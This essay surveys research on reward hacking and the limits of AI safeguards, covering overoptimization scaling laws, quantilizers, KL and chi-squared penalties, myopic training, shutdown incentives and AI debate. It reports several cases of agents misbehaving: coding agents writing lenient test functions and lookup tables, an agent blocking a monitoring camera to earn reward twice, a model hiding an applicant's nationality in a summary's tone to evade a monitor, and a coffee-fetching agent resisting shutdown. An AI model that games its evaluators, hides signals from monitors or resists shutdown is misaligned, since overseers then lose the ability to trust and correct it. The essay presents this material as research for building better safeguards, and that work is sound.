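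Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for human judgments. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons, optimized answers against the smaller models, and then scored the results with the large one.

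One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. To measure how much optimization this involves, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the selected answers differ statistically from the model's usual ones. For best-of-*n* sampling it is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the average true reward, measured from its starting level, closely followed

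*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. Roughly, *α* is how fast the true reward rises at the start of optimization, and *β* is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The slope of the curve is *α* − 2*βd*, so the true reward peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), where it equals *α*²/(4*β*). At twice that distance, it is back to its starting value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2. The true reward then peaks at 1.25 standard deviations, where *d* is 2.5, the KL divergence is 6.25 and *n* is about 1,400. Choosing among 60,000 answers would still give 1.16. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

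Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*), which peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1). It also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence works for comparing amounts of optimization within one method but not between methods. They noted that a small, well-targeted change could alter a model's behaviour substantially while barely changing the KL divergence.

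Some of Gao and colleagues' results offer some hope that safeguards degrade gracefully. Larger reward models had smaller values of *β*, so their errors did less damage. When the researchers replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Their best-of-*n* formula, chosen using data up to *n* = 1,000, also correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

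### Later tests of the curve

Newer work has mostly confirmed this gradual shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in *d* fit about equally well, so the exact formula remains uncertain.

Gao and colleagues could not find a neat rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and that a fraction *p* of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the gain in true reward is then at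 most

*σ*√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds roughly ln(*pM*), further optimization can't raise this limit and may exploit the reward model's errors. The safe amount of optimization therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward each one could produce. That maximum grew in line with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40 percent over that range. The fit was very good, but for the smallest reward models ln *M* fitted nearly as well. They tested best-of-*n* sampling and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, and left tests with actual training to future work.

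Whether best-of-*n* sampling gets worse at large *n* seems to depend on which answers the reward model ranks at the very top. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which too much selection inevitably lowers the true reward. But *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that on problems with checkable answers, best-of-*n* sampling can keep improving if correct answers dominate among the very highest scores. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as *n* increased, and the fall disappeared when researchers lowered the scores of unusual answers that the reward model was uncertain about.

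### Sudden changes in behaviour

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reported much less gradual failures than those in Gao's study. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game) and trained agents of different sizes on them. For five of the nine, larger agents earned less true reward than smaller ones. In four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size.

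In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true goal is a short average commute, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small agents merged, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Suppose twenty cars average 25 metres per second when the agent's car merges. If it stops instead and the other nineteen go at 30, the average rises to 28.5, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

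A simple model explains why such a change can be abrupt. Suppose honest driving earns 80 points on both the flawed reward and the true one. The best exploit earns only 10 points of true reward, and its flawed reward depends on the agent's skill. A small agent gets 70 points of flawed reward from it, a larger one 79 and a slightly larger one 81. The first two agents drive honestly because that scores higher, and the third uses the exploit. From the second agent to the third, the true reward falls by 70 points, but developers who watch only the flawed reward see it rise by one.

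In most of the tasks, the flawed and true rewards were also strongly correlated, so checking the correlation would have been falsely reassuring. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends is not enough to keep machine-learning systems safe. But they tested a limited number of agent sizes, and testing the sizes in between might show that some of the sudden drops they found were steep but gradual declines.

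The two studies from 2022 are easier to reconcile if we look at single questions. Gao's curves are averages over many prompts, and the scores for individual prompts jumped around a great deal. When the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, its best answer out of ten was "A sponge", with a true score of 0.48. The best of a hundred was about a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which scored 0.55. The large reward model that gave these scores was evidently imperfect too, since it rated a pothole above a sponge. When thousands of small switches like these happen at different points, their average is smooth. In the traffic task, one switch changed the agent's whole strategy, so averaging could not smooth out the change.

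### Predicting when an exploit takes over

Both studies are old and used much weaker systems than today's. Recent work on coding agents suggests that agents often come to rely on exploits quickly, but that researchers can sometimes predict when this will happen.

Suppose one attempt in a thousand exploits the verifier at the start of training, and each round doubles the odds. Exploits make up under 1 percent of attempts after three rounds, 6 percent after six, and half after ten. Although the odds double steadily, developers who chart the percentages will see a nearly flat line followed by a steep climb.

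In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this takeover in 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. In one version, the prompt mentions a function called run_tests that will evaluate the solution but doesn't supply it, so a model can write a lenient one itself. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step where at least half of the attempts are exploits.

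A model that exploited the loophole more often before training didn't always reach the onset sooner. The onset also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and chance. It came earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem, presumably because a rare exploit then had more opportunities to turn up and earn a reward.

To predict the onset, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the probabilities that the model solves each problem correctly, exploits it or does something else. The simulator draws random attempts from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities for the attempted problem and others by amounts learned from real runs. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for eight new training set-ups of a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3 percent. Running each set-up five times and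 taking the median gave a larger error, 23.5 percent, because the onset varied so much between runs.

In real training runs, problem orders chosen with the simulator delayed the onset by 97 percent on average compared with four ordinary orders.

This is good evidence that a steep rise can be predicted if somebody already knows about the exploit. All the runs drew on the same pool of problems, and the researchers had planted the loopholes and written detectors for them. The simulator cannot predict an exploit that was absent from all of its training runs.

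*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives an example of a misleading early trend. Coding models first tried to rewrite their tests and failed. They turned to honest solutions from about training step 10, but from about step 25 they began using a different exploit, which worked and soon dominated. This happened with two models and five random seeds. A developer who checked at step 20 would have seen the attempts at cheating decline and might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

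When reward hacking begins also depends on the kind of flaw. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted six biases in rewards based on written grading criteria and found that the onset of hacking varied widely between them. When a model starts exploiting one flaw is therefore a poor guide to when it will start exploiting another.

### Does a smooth curve today mean a smooth curve tomorrow?

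The reason to trust a smooth curve is that extrapolation has worked. Gao's formula predicted results for sixty times as many samples as in the data used to fit it, and later studies found similar curves with different models and methods.

But taking sixty times as many samples raised the KL divergence only from about 6 to 10, and every answer still came from the same language model, with no attempt to deceive the reward model. Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might break down once models can deliberately manipulate their rewards, and that this might bring sudden changes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits formulas with six coefficients to just 16 configurations, and warns that a close fit to existing data does not establish a universal law.

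True reward can also drop suddenly after following a smooth curve, even without deliberate manipulation. Suppose that, with the earlier constants (*α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2), one answer in 100,000 is an exploit that always gets the highest score from the reward model but has a true reward of −5. The chance that an exploit appears among *n* answers follows the same formula as Garrabrant's draws from a bell curve.

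| Answers sampled (*n*) | True reward without the exploit | Chance of selecting the exploit | Average true reward with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.01% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.18 | 0.1% | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 10% | 0.63 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 | 45% | −1.62 |

The two reward columns are almost the same up to a thousand answers, and with ordinary measurement noise a researcher probably couldn't tell them apart. At 60,000 answers, one system has lost a little of its gain, while the other is far worse than if it had never optimized. Gao's experiment went far enough to reveal an exploit this common in the models tested, but it probably wouldn't have revealed one that made up one answer in ten million.

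A smooth curve is therefore good evidence about the many small errors that optimizers already exploit, but weak evidence about a large exploit that no optimizer in the test was likely to find. Testers can get some warning of such an exploit by measuring partial progress as well as success, such as how many steps of a twenty-step attack a model completes.

### What detection and response add

Developers can survive a sudden rise in safeguard failures if they notice the first ones and react before there are many more. Suppose they notice each use of an exploit with probability *v*, the exploit is used *u* times a day, and a repair takes *r* days. On average, the exploit will be used about 1/*v* times before they notice it and another *u* × *r* times before the repair is ready.

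Suppose agents use an exploit 100 times a day, developers notice one use in fifty, and a repair takes three days. The agents would use the exploit about 350 times, 50 before developers notice it and 300 during the repair. If copies of the agent spread the exploit until they use it 10,000 times a day, the total rises to about 30,000. Better detection would hardly help then, because almost all of those uses happen during the repair. An automatic switch that stopped the agents within an hour of detection would cut the total to under 500.

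The time developers take to respond also uses up a safeguard's margin. If they need eight months to replace a safeguard and the optimizer's capacity doubles every four months, they have to start while the safeguard can still withstand two more doublings, before it has visibly failed.

Detection is often weak when it matters. Pan and colleagues tried to spot bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50 percent. One detector scored 88 percent on the pandemic task but only 57 percent on one of the traffic tasks. The other two detectors they reported in detail also scored below 60 percent on at least one task.

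Repairing the reward can help more than watching for failures. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement-learning formula implies if developers collect new human judgments and train a new reward model *k* times during the process. The true reward becomes

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d* + *β* ln *k*).

In this formula the peak is *k* times as far away and *k* times as high, so four reward models in succession would allow four times the improvement. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first, even though it has to judge answers that an optimizer has already pushed in odd directions. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of repetitions. New reward models also wouldn't correct mistakes in the human judgments, because each one would learn those mistakes again.

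Developers may be unable to repair exploits as fast as models find them. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report that reward hacks had begun to outpace the company's ability to filter or fix them. Some exploits also do all their damage the first time. If an agent copies private data to the open internet, repairing the sandbox afterward won't undo the leak, so the safeguard has to stop the first attempt by the strongest model that will ever run behind it.

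## Limiting how hard a system searches

Developers who doubt that a safeguard will stop a strong optimizer can limit how hard the optimizer searches. Their argument for safety then depends on the limit holding and on the system being safe at that level of search.

Arbital uses internet access to illustrate the difference between directing, limiting and opposing an AI. A directed AI makes good use of the internet because it aims for good outcomes and understands which actions lead to them. A limited AI that suddenly gets a connection does nothing with it, because its programmers haven't cleared it to think about that domain. Opposing an AI, which Arbital accepts only as a fallback, means expecting it to misuse the internet and trying to stop it, for instance by putting its processors in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

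Arbital's limits restrict which subjects an AI may think about. Other researchers have tried to limit how far an AI goes to get a high score, whatever the subject.

### Choosing at random from the best actions

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a kind of agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market. If it only maximizes its winnings, it may accidentally crash the market.

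A quantilizer starts from a base process that the developers trust, such as an experienced human choosing trades. It ranks the actions this process might take by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to how often the base process would take it. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base process, and as *q* shrinks it behaves more like a maximizer.

Suppose the base process takes action *a* with probability *p*(*a*), and the action has a cost *c*(*a*) of zero or more. The quantilizer takes each action with probability at most *p*(*a*)/*q*, because it spreads the same relative chances over a fraction *q* of the possibilities. Its expected cost is therefore at most

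Σ (*p*(*a*)/*q*) *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) Σ *p*(*a*) *c*(*a*),

which is 1/*q* times the expected cost of the base process.

The proof holds however much harm each action does, so the developers don't need to know which actions are harmful. If a human trader would cause a crash in one trade in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 1 percent would cause a crash in at most one trade in ten thousand. The risk reaches that limit only if every crash-causing trade ranks in the best 1 percent, which is what a worst-case opponent would arrange.

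No other method with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. To keep the guarantee for every possible cost function, a method can't make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was, and a quantilizer gives that full increase to the actions with the highest scores.

Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar guarantee. The chance of selecting a particular answer is at most the chance that it appears among *n* draws, which is at most *n* times its probability in a single draw. Picking the best of 100 answers therefore raises expected harm at most a hundredfold, the same bound as for a 1 percent quantilizer.

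### Repeated decisions and unsafe base processes

The guarantee covers only one decision. If the quantilizer makes 10,000 independent trades, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of a crash, the chance of at least one crash is 63 percent.

The guarantee is weaker when harm builds up over several steps. Suppose a disaster takes three actions in a row, and the human takes each one time in a hundred, causing the disaster one time in a million. If all three actions score well, a 1 percent quantilizer could take each one every time, which would make the disaster certain. Over three steps, the guarantee allows the risk to grow by a factor of 100³, or a million.

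The developers could restore the factor of 100 by having the quantilizer choose a whole plan at once, but they would give up most of the benefit. Suppose a plan consists of 100 independent decisions whose scores follow a bell curve. Choosing each decision from its best 1 percent of options raises its score by an average of about 2.7 standard deviations, while choosing the whole plan from the best 1 percent of plans raises each decision's score by an average of only about 0.27.

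*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that computes the best policy in polynomial time. It generalizes an approach that assumes independent costs, which may not hold when a disaster requires a combination of three actions.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the base process is. If the human causes a crash in one trade in a hundred, a 1 percent quantilizer might cause one every time. To show by testing that the risk of a crash is below one in a million, developers would need about three million trials without one, by the rule of three. They also have to assume that an action does the same harm whoever takes it. One trader's large sale may be harmless, but a thousand copies of a quantilizer making the same sale at once could cause a crash.

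In *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey (2019) gives a reason to trust a human base process. People who specify a reward may forget some possible failures, but they are unlikely to forget mistakes they often make. The forgotten failures should therefore be rare in human behaviour, and a quantilizer keeps them fairly rare. The argument is plausible for mistakes that people notice, but less so for harm they regularly cause without realising it.

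LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but developers use a related limit when they train language models.

### Penalties for straying from a base model

When developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, they usually subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with. The model then maximizes

average reward − *β* × KL,

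where KL is the same divergence that Gao and colleagues used to measure overoptimization, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

A small KL divergence doesn't give a quantilizer's guarantee. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer once in a billion attempts. A 1 percent quantilizer would give it at most once in ten million attempts, and its KL divergence from the original is ln 100, or about 4.6. A model that gives the answer once in a hundred attempts, and otherwise behaves like the original, has a KL divergence of only 0.15. The answer is ten million times as likely as before, but this adds little to the KL divergence, which takes the logarithm of the increase and weights it by how often the new model gives the answer.

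Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when an optimizer can exploit errors in its reward. They treat the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. The outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. If it is, extreme errors are rare but still common enough for the optimizer to exploit.

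Suppose the chance that the reward exceeds *t* is 1/*t*³ for one reward model, which is heavy-tailed, and *e*^(−*t*) for another, which isn't. An optimizer raises this chance to 10/*t*, which adds roughly 10 or more to the average reward. The table shows the KL divergence needed to do this for each model.

| Threshold *t* | New chance of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
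| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the optimizer can make the divergence arbitrarily small by exploiting rarer and larger errors. In the last row, the model changes only one answer in 100,000, so the true quality of its answers hardly changes, although its average reward is much higher. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward there is a model with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the law depends critically on the tail of the gap between the goal and the measure.

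Quantilizers have a version of this problem. Choosing at random among answers whose reward exceeds a threshold is the same as quantilizing. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error in the reward is independent of true value and has a heavy enough tail, the average true value falls back to that of the base process as the threshold rises. The bound on harm still holds in this case.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty lets true value rise without limit. But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a reward model is right about very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors about mediocre ones, overrating them as often as it underrates them. The highest rewards then go mostly to overrated mediocre answers, so selecting strongly enough for reward returns average quality to its starting level.

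Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. For the larger one, with 7 billion parameters, the rewards of 16,000 answers from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for text with an unusually high reward. Using the highest-reward text from this search in 1 percent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. These results are reassuring about those reward models, but they rest partly on a search failing to find anything worse. Kwa and colleagues say that they couldn't rule out heavier tails elsewhere, and that even where a catastrophic policy exists, training may not find it.

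Developers could cap the reward, since a capped reward has no heavy tail. But a cap would remove a stock-trading agent's incentive to avoid a huge loss.

### Choosing a better distance

*Correlated Proxies* recommends using the chi-squared divergence instead, which averages the ratio of new to old probability rather than the logarithm of that ratio. When the probability of the one-in-a-billion answer rises to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is 0.15 but the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

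With this measure, the penalty comes with a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the base policy's behaviour, and measure improvements over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) *χ*²)) / *r*,

provided that the new policy never does anything the base policy never does. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If *χ*² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If *χ*² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may have become worse. The formula also requires rewards with a finite variance, so errors with a heavy enough tail would defeat this penalty as well.

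The second recommendation is to compare the situations that two policies end up in as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions but drove blood sugar far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that penalties on action probabilities can't give such a guarantee in general. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers once but differ for agents that take many steps.

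The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood sugar (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
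| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that happened with no penalty, but only the second clearly improved on the base policy in all three tasks. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which is harder to find when nobody can measure the true reward. The new penalty is hard to compute, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate it. A strong optimizer might learn to exploit that network's errors.

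### Rewarding one step at a time

Designers can also limit how far ahead training counts rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later, so an agent can learn to take a harmless-looking step now that makes an exploit possible afterwards. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimization, which trains the agent only on the reward for its current step. To keep the agent useful over longer periods, an overseer adds a reward for steps that seem likely to help later. The agent then learns to plan ahead only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

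In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, sometimes all with the same answer, and then poor code that passed them. With myopic training on the same rewards, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. The researchers had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they believe this affected what it learned.

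In another experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's finances with more doubt. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's performance dropped sharply. The model with myopic training did about as well as possible without using nationality, and the swap made no difference.

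The third environment was a grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected this. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that they could earn the reward twice, while fully myopic agents didn't. When the overseer's judgments were noisier, an agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but it still performed well without blocking the camera over a range of planning horizons.

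Myopic training stops working if the overseer bases approval on results. Farquhar and colleagues rewarded each loan summary based on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone, because this led the fixed copy to better decisions. The same thing might happen if an overseer asked a prediction market how well a summary would do, since traders could notice the hidden signal and bet on success without mentioning it.

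The method also doesn't prevent exploits that fit into one step. The coding model could still submit a lookup table, and any agent still gains by impressing the overseer with a bad step. A model might also pursue longer plans for reasons this training didn't create. Richard Ngo made a related objection to myopic training in 2020, arguing that a model might learn to optimize on its own.

### Agents that don't try to fool their evaluator

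All of these methods still reward the agent for whatever scores well. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that developers shouldn't build agents that search for whatever their evaluator rates highly. Such an agent has a reason to look for plans that the evaluator overrates. If it searches well enough, it would be safe only with a perfectly robust evaluator, which nobody knows how to build.

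Turner would rather give the agent motives that concern the outcome itself. He cares about his brother, for example, and his judgment of what would be good for his brother is surely imperfect. But he doesn't look for plans that would fool that judgment, because such plans wouldn't help his brother. A coding agent that wanted to count days correctly would have no use for a lookup table, and the developers could get by with an imperfect test program. In Arbital's terms, Turner proposes to direct the agent.

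One reply is that even a sincere agent must use its own judgment to choose between plans. If it compares a huge number of them, the plan it rates highest may be one it has badly overrated, just as the largest of many draws from a bell curve is likely to be far above average. Turner answers that a thoughtful agent would know this and avoid such a search, because it wants good results rather than high ratings. That may be right, but the agent would have to recognise when a search had become dangerous.

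A more practical problem is how to give an agent these motives. Training searches for whatever the evaluator rewards, so it can strengthen the motives that lead an agent to write a lookup table as well as those that lead it to write a correct function. Turner's argument removes the need for a perfect evaluator only after training has produced the right agent, and it doesn't show how to produce that agent with an imperfect evaluator.

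Systems that search for ways to achieve a useful goal also tend to search for ways to do unwanted things. The agent that fetches coffee, for example, avoids being switched off because it could then no longer fetch the coffee. Arbital describes how this problem returns after each fix. If programmers make the AI want a shutdown button to exist, it will want nobody to press the button. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want to press it, it will prefer that people not want to. If they make it want to shut down after a press, it may build another agent to fetch the coffee. It is also hard to keep the AI from considering the button, because any accurate model of its surroundings includes it.

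### What limited search costs

Limits on search also block good actions that the base process rarely takes or the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a Go move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that myopic training would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved of it. They don't recommend myopic training for current systems, whose exploits developers can probably still detect and repair. The chi-squared penalty achieved about 85 percent of the possible improvement over the base policy in the traffic and blood-sugar tasks, but only 11 percent in the pandemic task.

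A quantilizer's loss is greatest on the hardest tasks. In the earlier programming example, one attempt in ten million was an honest solution and one in 100,000 was an exploit. A 1 percent quantilizer would solve that task honestly once in 100,000 attempts and exploit the tests once in a thousand. Lowering *q* to get more honest solutions would increase exploits by the same factor.

In return, the developers no longer have to assume that the agent will fail to find an exploit, because a quantilizer's bound stays the same however well the agent ranks its options. But they do have to assume that the base process rarely does harm, and this can stop being true when they replace it. If they use a newer coding model as the base, and training has taught that model to exploit the tests in one attempt in five, a 1 percent quantilizer may exploit them every time.

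The penalties also require a safe base model, and assumptions about how large the reward's errors are and how they relate to true value. Turner's proposal works only if training produces the intended motives. Myopic training requires steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and an overseer who judges them well. Farquhar and colleagues expect suitable steps to become shorter as agents become more capable, but they don't know how short they would need to be for an agent far more capable than its overseer.

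## When the overseer's own search has to succeed

An overseer is the person, model or procedure responsible for detecting bad behaviour. Myopic training, like many other safeguards, works only if the overseer notices what is wrong with a step. The overseer may spot a flaw in a short program at a glance, but has to search for one in a long argument or a large neural network, and the safeguard then depends on that search succeeding.

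Computational hardness works against the overseer when the overseer's own search has to succeed. If nobody can factor a certain large number, an eavesdropper can't read messages encrypted with it. But if an overseer would have to factor a large number to expose a lie, the same hardness assumption protects the liar. Cryptographers trust such an assumption under conditions such as random instances and decades of failed attacks, and those conditions give the overseer good reason to expect its search to fail.

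### Two models argue and a person judges

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Two copies of a model each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy said the most true and useful things. One copy's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

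"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One model suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point on which the models disagree, without comparing every destination in the world or thinking of the passport unprompted.

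A debate can therefore settle questions whose full answer is too long to check. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The rules require her to say how many of them are below 500 and how many are above. At least one of those figures must be wrong, and Bob, her opponent, points to it. Alice then has to split that half the same way. After about ten rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If her claim covered all numbers of up to 100 digits, the debate would take only about 330 rounds.

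Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent to point out flaws, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers have a short proof it can check.

To play perfectly, though, Bob has to know which half is wrong. That requires counting the primes in it, which no computer can do for 100-digit numbers. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Whether debate works with real models depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can establish where this is true.

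"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. This is an easy setting for an honest debater because neither agent could lie about a pixel.

### An argument whose error nobody can find

Tests in 2020 with people as the debaters cast doubt on the claim. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

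A version of their simplest example uses *N*, the product of two secret 1,024-bit primes. Both debaters know that *N* isn't prime, because a quick test can show this without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater still claims that *N* is prime, divides the possible factors up to the square root of *N* into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Nine of these ten statements are true. The honest debater knows that one is false, but anyone able to reliably identify it would also be able to factor *N*. If the honest debater guesses a range, the liar divides it into ten more. The debate will almost certainly end with a single number that doesn't divide *N*, and the judge will see that the liar was right about that number.

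Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to defeat debate, since the honest debater might persuade the judge that failing to find a factor proves nothing. The physics questions in their tests were harder because a liar could build a case from many plausible statements without knowing which were false, and the honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere. But a liar can say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge can't easily tell the two situations apart.

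If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks a single step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. For a 95 percent chance, the judge would have to check 950 steps. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can establish an argument only if it is small enough to search, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. They believe that no such argument exists for many important decisions.

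One response is to reduce the honest side's work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that the honest side can win in a feasible number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could check. For a large program, that would mean documenting why every part works.

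### Making the dishonest side find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, make the prover do the searching. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice must then choose a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim, and a human judges the last one. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was in the direction she named.

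Suppose Alice claims that *N* is prime and presents her ten ranges. Bob answers that exactly one of them contains a factor and that each has a 10 percent chance of being that one, which implies that *N* isn't prime. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably choose a range without one, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that range into ten, his estimates fall to 1 percent each and are off by only one point. So a liar gains very little by hiding an error she can't locate herself.

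More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find probabilities that Alice can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. He does this by repeatedly adjusting his estimates against her strategy, and he doesn't need much more computation than she does. But the bound on his computation grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim, so Alice can present only a few at a time.

This has a drawback for honest provers. Suppose a correct argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true, and Bob gives each a 99 percent chance. If he treats the steps as independent, he gives the conclusion a 37 percent chance, even though each of his estimates is off by just one percentage point. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with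 probability at most *ρε*, however the changes are correlated.

For a chain of 100 necessary steps, *ρ* is 100, because each step might fail on a different occasion. If two thirds of a drug's studies found it effective, *ρ* is 4 for the claim that most did, because a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. An honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the argument. If *d* is 3, this minimum is 1/256 when *ρ* is 4 and 1/100,000,000 when *ρ* is 100. Bob's estimates would have to be extremely precise for anyone to distinguish a reward that small from zero.

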